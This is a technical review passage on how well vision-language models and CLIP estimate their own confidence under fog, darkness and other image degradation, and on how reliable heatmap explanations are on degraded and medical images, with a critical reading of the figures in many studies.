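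Most of the open models overestimated the damage from blur and occlusion. Many predicted an accuracy of zero, although guessing on multiple-choice questions still gets some right. Two newer commercial models also underestimated their average accuracy across 11 kinds of visual task, Claude Sonnet 5.5 by 18 points and Gemini 3.8 Flash by 12. These results are encouraging, but they don't settle whether a gate would work, because a model that can predict its average accuracy on blurred images may still be unable to identify which of its answers are wrong.

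Two studies of models that also take sound are less encouraging. *Modality Fault Lines* (2026) asked four models to label their confidence low, medium or high. With the text, picture and sound all damaged, the share of wrong answers labelled "high" rose from 17% to 32%. *Omni-Modal Dissonance Benchmark* (Al Nazi, Roy Dipta and Parvez, 2026) replaced a clip's video, sound and text with unrelated material. People judged that declining to answer was right in about 98% of these cases. Gemini 2.0 declined 81% of the time when it responded directly, but only 51% when it reasoned first.

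### Small models in poor light

Open models let researchers compare stated confidence with token probability. Ferdous did this for two small models, Qwen2-VL-2B and SmolVLM, using 100 food photographs with four possible answers each. Ferdous tested each photograph clean and at three severities of six degradations: low light, compression, motion blur, glare, rotation and reduced resolution. This gave 3,800 predictions across the two models.

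In the darkest condition, Qwen2-VL-2B's accuracy fell from 0.99 to 0.22, but its average stated confidence fell by only 0.029 and its average token probability by 0.057. SmolVLM's accuracy fell from 0.97 to 0.42. It gave a readable confidence number in only one of 15 attempts with three different prompts.

Ferdous's main claim is that small models "know when they are wrong", because token probability ranks right answers above wrong ones even though stated confidence does not. The abstract gives an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.99 for Qwen2-VL-2B's token probability. How much this means depends on the number of errors behind each figure:

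| Condition (Qwen2-VL-2B) | Errors in about 100 answers | AUROC, token probability | AUROC, stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1 | 0.92 | 0.49 |
| Mildest compression | 1 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Strongest motion blur | 7 | 0.96 | 0.57 |
| Strongest glare | 13 | 0.91 | 0.69 |
| Darkest | 78 | 0.62 | 0.68 |

On the clean images, only one of the 100 answers was wrong, so the AUROC of 0.92 depends on that single error. Its 95% confidence interval, 0.86 to 0.97, understates the uncertainty because Ferdous calculated it by resampling those 100 answers, and every resample that contains an error contains the same one.

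Ferdous calls the advantage of token probability statistically robust in four conditions, but the model made only one error in each. Ferdous warns against trusting the perfect AUROC of stated confidence under mild compression because it is based on so few errors, but the 0.99 for token probability in that condition is based on the same error.

The conditions with 5 to 13 errors are better evidence, and token probability outperformed stated confidence in all of them, usually by a wide margin. But more than half of Qwen2-VL-2B's errors in the experiment came from the darkest condition, where token probability was close to chance and slightly worse than stated confidence. SmolVLM's token probability was also weaker where errors were common, with an AUROC of 0.67 in the strongest glare and 0.54 in the darkest condition.

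### Measuring the fog in metres

Fauzan and Surya (2026), in *How Murky Before a VLM Knows It Cannot See?*, give the claim a better test. They used 1,000 photographs (fewer for two of the five small models) and asked what object was inside a red box, again with four options. They added artificial fog with a formula from atmospheric optics. If $J$ is the light from an object at distance $z$ and $B$ is the brightness of the fog, the camera records

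$$I = J\,t + B\,(1-t), \qquad t = e^{-3.912\,z/V},$$

where $V$ is the visibility, the distance at which a black object keeps only 2% of its contrast. For an object 13.8 metres away, the typical depth in these scenes, 42% of its light gets through at a visibility of 62.5 metres, 3% at 15.6 metres and 0.1% at 7.8 metres. Software estimated the distances, so the figures in metres are approximate.

Qwen3-VL-2B's accuracy fell from 0.97 at 62.5 metres to 0.74 at 15.6 metres, and the AUROC of its internal confidence fell from 0.98 to 0.89. Because about a quarter of its answers were wrong at 15.6 metres, the 0.89 is based on far more errors than most of Ferdous's figures. InternVL3.5-2B and Gemma-4-E2B had AUROCs of 0.83 and 0.86 at 15.6 metres. Ferdous's claim therefore seems right for images that are degraded but still partly legible.

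At 1.95 metres, Qwen3-VL-2B's accuracy was 0.25, the same as guessing, and its AUROC was 0.53. A low AUROC is unavoidable here because no score can predict which guesses will be correct. A good score would give every answer a confidence of 0.25, but the model's average was 0.81. For the four models that were confident on clear images, average confidence in the thickest fog was between 0.68 and 0.84. The same reasoning applies to Ferdous's darkest condition, where Qwen2-VL-2B's accuracy was also at the level of guessing. The main fault there was that confidence stayed high, and the poor ranking may just mean there was little left to see.

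A confidence gate uses the same threshold for clear and foggy images, so it accepts wrong answers when confidence stays high as accuracy falls. On clear images, Qwen3-VL-2B got 99% of answers right. In fog or murky water with visibility of 15.6 metres or less, only 45% of its answers with an internal confidence of at least 0.9 were right. Under the same conditions, the figure was 50% for InternVL3.5-2B and 46% for Gemma-4-E2B.

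Asking the model to take poor visibility into account didn't fix its stated confidence. These figures are for Qwen3-VL-2B on the first 300 photographs:

| Visibility | Accuracy | Stated confidence | Stated confidence when told to give a low number if the image is unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| 62.5 m | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| 15.6 m | 0.74 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| 7.8 m | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.92 |
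| 1.95 m | 0.22 | 0.90 | 0.96 |

A fifth answer option, "I cannot tell, the image is too unclear to decide", worked much better. At 7.8 metres of visibility, the four confident models chose it for 85% to 97% of the questions. The wording mattered for Qwen3-VL-2B, which chose the option only 53% of the time at the same visibility when it read "I don't know". SmolVLM2 chose "I cannot tell" even for 96% of the clear photographs.

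The extra option also failed on yes-or-no questions, such as whether the object in the box was a bus. At 7.8 metres the four models used it for at most 10% of these questions. In the thickest fog they answered "no" to almost everything, so half their answers were right, and their average internal confidence was between 0.92 and 1.00. A "no" may have meant that no bus was visible. High confidence in that would be reasonable, but "no" is the wrong answer when fog hides a bus.

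Fauzan and Surya also checked the fog in a standard set of image corruptions that many robustness studies use. Its five severities correspond to visibilities of roughly 110 down to 55 metres, and accuracy hardly changed at any of them. A study that stops at "severity 5" may therefore not test the conditions in which these models fail. Confidence can also become less reliable without a drop in accuracy. *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models* (Sui, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that mild corruption sometimes raised the accuracy of the 13 VLMs tested while making the probabilities of the answer options less reliable.

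It is unclear how far these results apply to larger models. In the thickest fog, Qwen3-VL-4B's stated confidence fell to 0.61 while its internal confidence stayed at 0.84, the reverse of the usual pattern. According to Fauzan and Surya's summary of *Bigger or Cheaper?* (2026), larger models in the older Qwen2-VL family had better internal confidence, but their stated confidence remained weak.

Averaging internal confidence over several questions may help even where single scores are poor. Kim and Moon had models answer five questions of each kind without access to the correct answers, then averaged the token probabilities. They tested whether these averages predicted where a model was stronger or weaker than other models' results would suggest. The correlation was 0.26 on average for open models, against 0.12 for the models' own predictions. For the extra accuracy a model lost at lower resolution,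 the correlations were 0.23 and 0.13. These correlations are weak, but the method needs no labelled images, so an operator could use it as an early warning that a camera or a new site is causing problems.

### When every score is nearly the same

Confidence scores can be useless for a gate even on clean images. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (Erol, 2026) tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B with its weights compressed to 4 bits each so that it would run on small devices. On 2,000 questions about everyday photographs, the model's average token probability was 0.999 and its accuracy was 55.6%, which gives an ECE of 0.443. All the scores were above 0.9. A gate with a threshold of 0.9, 0.95 or 0.99 would have accepted essentially every answer, including the 44% that were wrong.

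The scores may still carry some information for a gate, although Erol concludes that they carry none. An average of 0.999 doesn't mean they are all identical. If right answers scored slightly higher than wrong ones, a threshold between them could work, as in the earlier example with scores of 0.99 and 0.98. A hospital would need labelled examples to find that threshold, though, and a tiny change in the scores could make it useless.

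The same model's confidence scores were about as high on captions, where its accuracy was 91%. SmolVLM2-500M, a much smaller model, was underconfident on captions, with most scores between 0.37 and 0.63 despite an accuracy of 92%. Part of this gap comes from the measurement, because a caption has many possible wordings, which lowers the probability of each word, and Erol counted a caption as correct if it shared a single content word with the reference. A short answer may be a single token to which the model assigns high probability. A confidence threshold chosen for one task can fail badly on another. Erol didn't run the calibration test on the uncompressed model, so compression may not be the cause.

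### Temperature scaling

The usual repair for scores that are too high or too low is temperature scaling. A network gives each possible label $k$ a raw score $z_k$, and dividing these by a constant $T$ before turning them into probabilities makes the model more or less confident:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

A $T$ above 1 spreads the probability more evenly, and a $T$ below 1 concentrates it on the top label. Neither changes which label is on top, so accuracy stays the same. Developers choose the $T$ that best fits a set of labelled images.

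For a single stated confidence $c$, the same operation gives

$$c' = \frac{c^{1/T}}{c^{1/T} + (1-c)^{1/T}}.$$

Ferdous fitted $T$ to Qwen2-VL-2B's stated confidence on clean images. The model typically stated 0.90 but was right 99% of the time, so it was slightly underconfident. The fitted value, $T = 0.50$, raises 0.90 to $0.81/(0.81 + 0.01) = 0.988$, and it reduced ECE on clean images from 0.090 to 0.002.

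In the darkest condition, scaling with the same $T$ raised the average stated confidence from 0.87 to about 0.98, although accuracy was 0.22. ECE rose from 0.650 to 0.756. Ferdous mentions only this failure in the text, but in the full results scaling raised ECE in 5 of the 18 degraded conditions, including the strongest glare, motion blur and loss of resolution.

Ferdous explains the failure by saying that rescaling a nearly constant score can't add information. That is true, and the AUROC would not change because the formula preserves the order of the scores. But ECE got worse because the model was underconfident on clean images, so the correction raised its confidence, which was already much too high on dark ones. A model that was overconfident on clean images would get a $T$ above 1, which would also help somewhat on dark images. Ovadia and colleagues saw this with their image classifiers,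 where scaling generally improved on the raw scores under distortion. However, ECE still rose steeply as the distortion grew, and ensembles did better.

### Training a model to state its confidence

Developers can also train the model itself. *VL-Calibration* describes a method that separates seeing from reasoning. The model describes the image and rates its confidence in the description, then reasons about the question and rates its confidence in the reasoning. Software combines the two ratings with a harmonic mean,

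$$c = \frac{2\,c_{\text{see}}\,c_{\text{reason}}}{c_{\text{see}} + c_{\text{reason}}},$$

which stays close to the lower one. Ratings of 0.9 and 0.3 give 0.45, where an ordinary average would give 0.6.

Training uses reinforcement learning, with a reward for a correct answer and a penalty of $(c - y)^2$, where $c$ is the model's stated confidence and $y$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the model is right 70% of the time on some kind of question, the average penalty is $0.7(1-c)^2 + 0.3c^2$, which is smallest at $c = 0.7$. The average reward is therefore highest when the model states its true chance of being right.

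The rating for seeing needs its own target, but nobody had labelled the descriptions as right or wrong, so the researchers used a substitute. It is high when the model was fairly certain of each word in the description and hiding 80% of the image's patches greatly changes those words' probabilities, which suggests that the model used the image. A model that confidently misreads a blurred 7 as a 1 could meet both conditions, so the substitute can be high even when the description is wrong.

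On 13 sets of questions, the method lowered the average ECE of Qwen3-VL-4B's stated confidence from 0.421 to 0.098, compared with 0.167 for the best competing method. AUROC, which measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, rose from 0.524 to 0.763. But ECE was still 0.335 on the expert-level questions of MMMU-Pro, where accuracy was 46%. Most of the sets contain reasoning problems with diagrams, and none was designed to test fog or darkness. *Linking Perception, Confidence and Accuracy in MLLMs* (2026) proposes a reward that addresses damaged images more directly by encouraging lower confidence on an altered copy of the image. Such a reward could also teach a model to lose confidence when the damage is harmless.

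Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence*, asked whether a model trained with VL-Calibration actually bases its confidence on what it has just written. They replaced the image description, the reasoning or the answer with a different version, left the rest alone and compared the probabilities of the possible confidence ratings. The table gives the share of replacements that made almost no difference, across four sets of mathematical questions:

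| Replaced text | Qwen3-VL-4B | After VL-Calibration training |
|---|---|---|
| Image description | about 40% | 82–90% |
| Reasoning | 18–23% | 34–48% |
| Answer | 58–72% | 78–89% |

The reasoning mattered more than the other two, but all three mattered less after training. In another test, Yang and colleagues stopped the model from using parts of its own text when it chose a rating. Confidence fell slightly as they hid more of the text, then rose again when they hid all of it. Confidence also did not consistently fall after the model wrote phrases such as "let me recheck".

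The comparison before and after training is not exact. The original model gave one rating after free-form text, while the trained model gave two ratings in a fixed format, and the researchers averaged the changes in both ratings. The model could still see the image and the question, so it may have had good reason to ignore a swapped description. Ignoring a swapped answer is harder to defend, because the rating is supposed to be the chance that that answer is right.

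The two sets of results are compatible. A model can learn from the image and question alone that it usually gets problems of a certain type right, and a rating based on that could be well calibrated and rank answers fairly well. But the rating would not show that the model had checked its reasoning for this answer. It might also be unreliable on a type of image missing from training, where experience of similar questions is a poor guide. A doctor should therefore not treat a rating of 9 out of 10 as confirmation that the written reasons above it are sound.

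### Recognising unfamiliar objects with CLIP

So far the right answer has always been among the options. A CLIP-type model that knows only a fixed list of labels will also give one of them to a picture of something else entirely. Out-of-distribution detection tries to flag such pictures. As *Respecting Modality Gap in Post-hoc Out-of-distribution Detection with Pre-trained Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes, the pioneering method for CLIP was maximum concept matching (MCM), from 2022. It needs no extra training. CLIP compares the image with the text for each known label, and software converts the similarities $s_k$ into a score:

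$$S = \max_k \frac{e^{s_k/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{s_j/\tau}}.$$

If $S$ is below a threshold, the system flags the image as unfamiliar. Here $\tau$ is a temperature like the $T$ above.

Suppose the only labels are "dog" and "cat", and $\tau$ is 0.01. A photograph of a dog might have similarities of 0.30 and 0.22, which gives a score of 0.9997. A photograph of a toaster might have similarities of 0.23 and 0.22, which gives a score of 0.73, so a threshold of 0.9 would reject it.

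The formula depends only on the differences between similarities, so it can give a high score to an image that fits neither label and a low score to an ordinary image that fits both. A wolf with similarities of 0.28 to "dog" and 0.20 to "cat" scores 0.9997, the same as the dog, because it is much more like a dog than a cat. If the labels were two similar breeds of dog, an ordinary dog with similarities of 0.30 and 0.29 would score 0.73, the same as the toaster.

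Later methods add "negative" labels for things outside the list, such as "toaster", and flag images that match those labels better than the listed ones. This depends on choosing negative labels that match the unfamiliar images the system will meet, and labels made from text often don't. AdaNeg tries to reduce this mismatch by learning from likely unfamiliar images as they arrive. *T-QPM* (2026) points out that existing detectors are also built for a fixed setting and don't model gradual change. A detector may therefore need a new threshold as a camera's pictures change over the seasons.

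These detectors look for unfamiliar content, so they can miss images that are familiar but degraded. For example, a detector that correctly treats a dog in thick fog as familiar gives no warning that the dog is barely visible. Ferdous recommends checking image quality separately before the image reaches the model. The detectors also offer little assurance against deliberate attacks, which most of this work does not address, according to *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (2026).

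### CLIP's confidence on sketches and unusual photographs

When the labels are familiar but the pictures look different, CLIP's probabilities are better calibrated on average than those of the small text-generating models were in fog and darkness. *M-PFT* (2026) tested CLIP on four variants of ImageNet: newly collected photographs, black-and-white sketches, artistic renditions, and photographs that are naturally hard for classifiers. CLIP's average ECE was 3.9% without further training and 2.0% with the paper's own method, which adjusts CLIP using labelled examples. These pictures are unusual but mostly legible, so the results don't show how well calibrated CLIP is when little of the image can be made out.

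Attempts to make CLIP more accurate can undo some of this. Test-time prompt tuning adjusts the vectors that represent the wording CLIP uses for each label. It does this separately for every new image, without knowing the right answer, by making the predictions more confident. *D-TPT* (2025) reports that across 11 image datasets, the basic method raised accuracy but worsened calibration, as one might expect from a procedure that rewards confidence. Compared with untuned CLIP, the paper's modified version raised accuracy by 0.68 points and lowered ECE by 1.10 points on the four ImageNet variants.

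*Respect Your Zero-Shot Uncertainty* (2026) takes a simpler approach, restoring the average spread of the probabilities to roughly what it was before the adjustment. This gave the lowest average ECE on the same four variants for each of the five adaptation methods it tested on one version of CLIP. The correction relies on the original CLIP's uncertainty being about right, which is plausible for sketches and artwork but less certain for images on which CLIP itself is badly calibrated.

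A low average ECE can also hide poor performance on some labels, as average coverage did in Sharma and Dutta's tests on sketches.

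## Heatmaps on degraded and unfamiliar images

### How researchers score a heatmap

A heatmap method that misrepresents a model on clear images is unlikely to become accurate in fog, so its accuracy on ordinary images is the baseline. Because nobody knows exactly which pixels a network used, most comparisons rely on two indirect tests, called deletion and insertion.

The deletion test masks an image's patches in the order the heatmap ranks them, most important first, and measures the model's confidence in its original answer after each step. If the ranking is right, confidence should fall early, so a smaller area under the confidence curve indicates a better ranking. Suppose confidence is 0.9 on the whole image, then 0.3, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 as the mask grows to a quarter, half, three-quarters and all of it. The area is 0.25. With a poor heatmap, the same steps might give 0.8, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1,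 for an area of 0.55. The insertion test starts from a blank or heavily blurred image and restores the patches in the same order, so a larger area is better.

A photograph full of grey squares is unlike the images in the network's training data. Kowsar, Rezaei and colleagues note in *A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods* that both tests are sensitive to this difference. The squares themselves may lower confidence, whatever they cover. Anani and colleagues suspected this effect when deleting an uninformative grid of pixels hurt their classifiers' performance.

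One answer is to retrain the network. In a test called ROAR, researchers remove the top-ranked pixels from all the images, train a new network on what remains and measure how far accuracy falls. Because the new network is trained on masked images, the masks are no longer unfamiliar to it. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model* (Elangovan and Ting, 2026) reports that many popular methods ranked pixels no better than chance on this test. However, ROAR tests a different network from the one the heatmap explained. If the lung and a corner marker both indicate the diagnosis, a network trained without the marker can learn from the lung, and ROAR would then give a low score to a heatmap that correctly showed the original network's reliance on the marker.

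A gentler mask, such as blur, also helps, though it still corrupts the image. The performance information curve, one of the measures Kowsar and colleagues use, starts with a blurred picture, restores regions step by step, and divides the confidence at each step by the confidence on the original. Inpainting software can instead fill the gap with realistic background, but the fill is also evidence. For example, healthy-looking tissue painted over a diseased patch supports the answer "healthy".

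Sanity checks do not use masks. Besides randomising a network's weights, researchers can train a network on shuffled labels and compare its heatmaps with those of a properly trained one. Kowsar and colleagues recall that several widely used methods produced similar maps in both cases. Passing such a check is only a minimum requirement, since a map can depend on the weights and still misrepresent how the network uses them.

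### VLM heatmaps on ordinary images

VLMs add a complication because the question may give away the answer. Ky, Ghamizi and Cordy (2026), in *Measuring Cross-Modal Synergy*, asked a VLM whether a picture contained a tennis racket and used a human-drawn box around the racket as the heatmap. Deleting the boxed region hardly lowered the model's confidence, which they treat as a failure of the deletion test. But the box marks where the racket is, which may not be what the model used. The deletion test can't distinguish between two explanations. The model may have answered from the question alone, in which case the test correctly showed that it didn't rely on the boxed region. Or it may have used the image but been able to answer from the question once the racket was deleted, in which case the test missed that use.

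Their alternative masks the top-ranked patches and the top-ranked words, separately and together. If $f$ is the model's confidence, the score for deletion at each step is

$$f(\text{both masked}) - f(\text{patches masked}) - f(\text{words masked}) + f(\text{nothing masked}).$$

Suppose confidence is 0.9 with nothing masked and 0.5 with the patches, the words, or both masked. The score is 0.5 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 0.9 = 0.4, which means the answer depended on the patches and words together. If masking the patches leaves confidence at 0.9, the score is 0, so a question that can be answered from the text alone no longer affects the comparison of heatmaps. The final score averages this value over all steps, along with an equivalent for insertion.

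Ky and colleagues compared eight methods and a random ranking on three open VLMs with 2 to 7 billion parameters, using three sets of questions chosen to be hard to answer without the image:

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.073 |
| TAM and LLaVA-CAM, designed for VLMs | 0.081 each |
| Grad-CAM | 0.084 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.089 |
| Attention rollout | 0.101 |
| AttnLRP, relevance propagation adapted to attention | 0.102 |

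The best method beat random ranking by 0.029, while scores for a single method typically varied by 0.10 to 0.14 from question to question. The difference is statistically clear over many questions, but it would be hard to rely on for one image. The two methods designed for VLMs gained only 0.008. Ky and colleagues suggest that these work rather like object detectors, marking what a person expects to see. Attention rollout did well here despite complaints that attention maps are noisy, so its rankings may be better than the appearance of its maps suggests.

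The score still depends on masked inputs, so it has the same problem with unfamiliar images. It agreed closely with a much slower calculation from game theory (a rank correlation of 0.92), but that calculation masks inputs too. Ky and colleagues also found that the methods' ranking when images were masked was unrelated to their ranking when text was masked, which they attribute to redundancy between image and text. Part of the reason may simply be that each method ranks patches and words separately, and could do one well and the other badly.

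The patch-text similarity map has a different weakness. Zimmermann and Boussard (2025), in *Needle in a Patched Haystack*, studied it in ColPali, a model that searches for document pages. ColPali compares each word of a query with every patch of a page, takes the best match for each word and adds these up:

$$\text{score} = \sum_{i} \max_{j}\ \langle q_i, d_j\rangle,$$

where $q_i$ is the vector for a word and $d_j$ the vector for a patch. They object that such similarities have no direct link to a model's decision. For ColPali that seems too strong, because the brightest patch for each word does enter the score. It holds better for Gemma-3, another model they tested, which writes text and doesn't choose its words by comparing them with patches. Their other objection applies to both. By the time of the comparison, each patch vector has absorbed information from the rest of the page, so a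 bright patch need not be where the evidence was.

Researchers tested the heatmaps on artificial pages with one special patch, which they moved through every position. On a white page with a single black patch, ColPali's brightest patch was never the right one, although the black patch usually ranked near the top. A ring of patches near the bottom left behaved oddly wherever the black patch was, and the researchers traced this to the image encoder. ColQwen, a related model, also favoured particular regions. Accuracy rose as the pages came to resemble real documents, first with one word, then with a different word in every other patch, then with filler text. The maps were therefore least reliable on the pages least like the training data. However, the test measured only whether the maps highlighted the right location, and a map that highlights the wrong patch may accurately reflect an error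 by the model itself.

The heatmap method that works best on everyday photographs may not work best on medical images. Kowsar and colleagues ranked 11 methods by six measures on ImageNet and ten sets of medical images. For a ResNet-50 network, Grad-CAM fell from an average rank of 2.67 on ImageNet to 7.78 on CT scans. SmoothGrad ranked first on eye images for the same network but last overall for a vision transformer. Grad-CAM was the best method for that transformer, but occlusion was best for CLIP's image encoder, which has the same basic design, so how a network was trained also matters.

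### What corruption does to heatmaps

Repetto, Maljkovic and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Explainable AI in Medical Image Recognition*, measured how much heatmaps shift when medical images are degraded. They trained four convolutional networks and four transformers to classify skin-lesion photographs, retinal scans and children's chest X-rays. They reduced the images' contrast, compressed them as JPEGs or added speckle noise. For comparison, they also attacked 100 images per method, changing each pixel value by at most 2/255 to shift the heatmap without changing the classifier's answer.

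The figures below are for ResNet-50 on skin lesions. They use structural similarity, which compares local brightness, contrast and pattern, and equals 1 for identical maps.

| Change to the image | Accuracy | Grad-CAM | Grad-CAM++ | SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reduced contrast | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.62 |
| JPEG compression | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.61 |
| Speckle noise | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.78 | 0.61 |
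| Attack on the heatmap | 0.91 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.62 |

Reduced contrast barely affected ResNet-50's accuracy, which was 0.91 on the original images. Plain gradient maps changed considerably, scoring 0.36, but Grad-CAM and its variant Grad-CAM++ barely changed, so Repetto and colleagues' statement that reduced contrast considerably changed the explanations is only partly true for this network. On ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network, Grad-CAM's score fell to 0.60 under the same change, again with no loss of accuracy. Compression and noise lowered ResNet-50's accuracy by 14 and 18 points, so some of the change in its heatmaps under those conditions must reflect changed answers.

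SmoothGrad is the paper's overall choice for convolutional networks, but its scores are suspiciously similar across conditions, at about 0.61 under lower contrast, heavy noise and a deliberate attack. SmoothGrad uses random noise, so two maps of the same image will differ a little. This randomness could account for much of the gap between 0.61 and 1, in which case SmoothGrad is steadier than its scores indicate. Redrawing the maps on unchanged images would show how much of the gap is due to randomness.

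The choice of measure can also reverse the ranking of methods. On a vision transformer with compressed images, AttnLRP scored 0.76 for structural similarity, while LibraGrad, which corrects the flow of gradients in transformers, scored 0.42. The researchers' own measure smooths both heatmaps slightly and compares how they spread importance over the image. On that measure, AttnLRP scored 0.59 and LibraGrad 0.79. A doctor who wants to know roughly where to look would care more about the second measure.

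Speckle noise also changed AttnLRP's maps on this transformer more than the attack did, with a structural similarity of 0.72 after the noise and 0.95 after the attack. The attack was designed to do harm, but it could change the pixels only very slightly, while noise from a poor sensor has no such limit. A heatmap that changes little under a small attack may therefore still be unreliable on a degraded image.

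### Adapting a model to a new hospital

Hospitals can respond to distribution shift with test-time adaptation, which adjusts a model using unlabelled images from the new site. Bahumanya, Harshith and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Stability of Test-Time Adaptation in Computational Pathology*, tested how this affects heatmaps. They ran 16 adaptation methods and a no-adaptation control on five classifiers of tissue slides, for a total of 2,958 runs. They used two datasets, one covering five hospitals and the other nine types of tissue. In each run they drew heatmaps for the same images before and after adaptation, so any difference between the heatmaps came from the change to the model.

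They combined six measures of similarity into a score where 1 means no change. The last column gives the average change in AUROC for the diagnosis, across all five networks:

| Method | What it adjusts | ResNet-50 | EfficientNet-B3 | ViT-B/16 | Change in AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BN-Adapt | averages and variances of internal features | 0.633 | 0.479 | 1.000 | −0.016 |
| Tent | scaling of internal features, to make answers more certain | 0.895 | 0.482 | 1.000 | +0.001 |
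| CoTTA | the network, continually as images arrive | 0.839 | 0.776 | 0.995 | +0.001 |
| T3A | only the templates that define each class | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | −0.134 |

Heatmaps moved a lot in the two convolutional networks and hardly at all in the three transformers. This is weak evidence about transformers in general, because the researchers kept most of each one frozen. BN-Adapt probably had nothing to adjust in them, since transformers don't normally store the averages it replaces.

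Some of this movement may be justified, because slides from a new hospital can be stained differently. But no method raised average AUROC by more than 0.001, so a hospital using a convolutional network would have seen its explanations change with almost no improvement in the answers.

T3A did worse. It made the diagnoses much less accurate and raised the calibration error by 0.199, yet a pathologist would have seen the same reassuring heatmaps as before. Bahumanya and colleagues explain that T3A leaves the main network unchanged, but a heatmap for the adapted model's answer should normally also depend on the new templates. A score of exactly 1.000 on every network suggests that the heatmaps still explained the original classifier's answers, which the system no longer used.

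The researchers also found 54 runs in which accuracy stayed nearly constant but calibration error rose by more than 0.05. Of these, 51 used T3A or LAME, another method that leaves heatmaps unchanged. The researchers suggest logging heatmap changes as a warning that needs no labels. This might catch a model that has changed the basis for its predictions, but it would have missed nearly all of these calibration failures.

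### Using uncertainty to steady a heatmap

Some explanation methods select a small set of image regions instead of scoring every pixel. They divide the image into regions and add them one at a time, each time choosing the region that most improves a score for the whole set. According to *Uncertainty-Aware Subset Selection for Robust Visual Explainability under Distribution Shifts* (Gupta, Prasad and Ramakrishnan, 2025), existing versions pick fragments and irrelevant background on unfamiliar images.

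They changed the part of the score that reflects the model's confidence. Their software adds random noise to the network's weights several times and measures how sensitive the output is at each layer. It compares the result with the values for training images, and regions that produce unusual sensitivity count for less. The method needs no retraining. They tested it on a bird classifier and on GroundingDINO, a VLM that finds objects named in text. These are their results for one way of cutting up the image:

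| Model and images | Insertion, before | Insertion, after | Deletion, before | Deletion, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, familiar collection | 0.725 | 0.737 | 0.027 | 0.027 |
| Birds, another collection | 0.523 | 0.556 | 0.017 | 0.016 |
| Birds, distorted images | 0.368 | 0.380 | 0.018 | 0.017 |
| GroundingDINO, familiar photographs | 0.351 | 0.373 | 0.073 | 0.126 |
| GroundingDINO, distorted photographs | 0.044 | 0.088 | 0.030 | 0.026 |

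"Before" is the existing method and "after" is the paper's. The gains for birds were small but consistent. For GroundingDINO, insertion scores improved in every comparison, but deletion scores got worse in seven of eight. The selected regions were better at revealing the object, but the model could still find it from the rest of the image after they were removed. The new method is therefore worse here at identifying which regions the model needs.

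The table is weaker evidence for the paper's starting point that shift damages heatmaps. The existing method's insertion score fell from 0.725 on familiar birds to 0.523 on the other collection, but its deletion score also fell, from 0.027 to 0.017, and a lower deletion score is supposed to be better. A simple explanation for both drops is that the model is less confident on unfamiliar birds even when it sees the whole picture, which lowers both curves whatever the heatmap shows. Dividing by the confidence on the full image, as the performance information curve does, would remove much of this effect.

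### When two methods disagree about the same model

Elangovan and Ting argue that "this model has stable explanations" is an incomplete claim, like reporting statistical significance without naming the test. Stability, in their view, belongs to a model and an explanation method together. They trained three convolutional networks to sort chest X-rays into five classes and compared two stages of training, before and after fine-tuning of the deeper layers. They kept only the 2,430 X-rays that all three networks classified correctly at both stages. For each, they measured how far the highlighted areas at the two stages overlapped:

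| Network | LayerCAM | Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 | 0.777 | 0.643 |
| DenseNet201 | 0.699 | 0.690 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.519 | 0.383 |

InceptionV3 is the most stable network when measured with LayerCAM, but the second most stable with Grad-CAM++. Both methods are variants of Grad-CAM, but LayerCAM assigns a weight to each position in a feature map, while Grad-CAM++ assigns one weight to the whole map.

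The methods disagree most for InceptionV3 on COVID-19 X-rays, where the overlap is 0.720 with LayerCAM and 0.404 with Grad-CAM++. If the highlighted areas were the same size at both stages, about 84% of the area stayed in place according to LayerCAM and 58% according to Grad-CAM++. A hospital checking whether fine-tuning had changed what the model based its COVID-19 diagnoses on could reach either conclusion, depending on which method it used.

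Heatmaps alone can't resolve this. The hospital could cover the area that Grad-CAM++ no longer highlights and run both versions of the model on the covered image. If confidence falls much more in the earlier version than in the later one, the change in the Grad-CAM++ heatmap reflected a real change in the model. The paper compares only the heatmaps.

The paper's figures suggest a conclusion that goes further than its own, which is that a claim about stability has to name the measure too. When stability is measured by the correlation between the maps from the two stages, ResNet50V2 was the most stable network under both methods (0.403 and 0.506), although it came last in overlap. InceptionV3 was more stable under Grad-CAM++ than under LayerCAM by this measure, the reverse of the result above.

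Elangovan and Ting argue that one well-chosen method is not enough, because there is no agreed way to match methods to networks. They also argue that explanations matter even when accuracy holds, because doctors and regulators want explanations they can trust. They largely accept the objection that different methods measure different things and ought to disagree, and take it as a reason to test more than one. Their advice to prefer networks such as DenseNet201, on which the methods agree, is harder to defend, because two closely related methods can agree and both be wrong.

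### Finding a misleading cue before it fails

A heatmap would be most valuable if it exposed a model's reliance on a misleading cue, such as a hospital's marker, before the model moved to a hospital with different markers. Heatmaps do this best for someone who already suspects the marker. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, studied users who don't know what to look for. The researchers planted artefacts in training images so that models demonstrably relied on them, and found heatmaps ineffective at revealing that reliance, especially when the artefact had no clear location, such as a blurred background. Heatmaps also sometimes pointed to an artefact that the model did not use.

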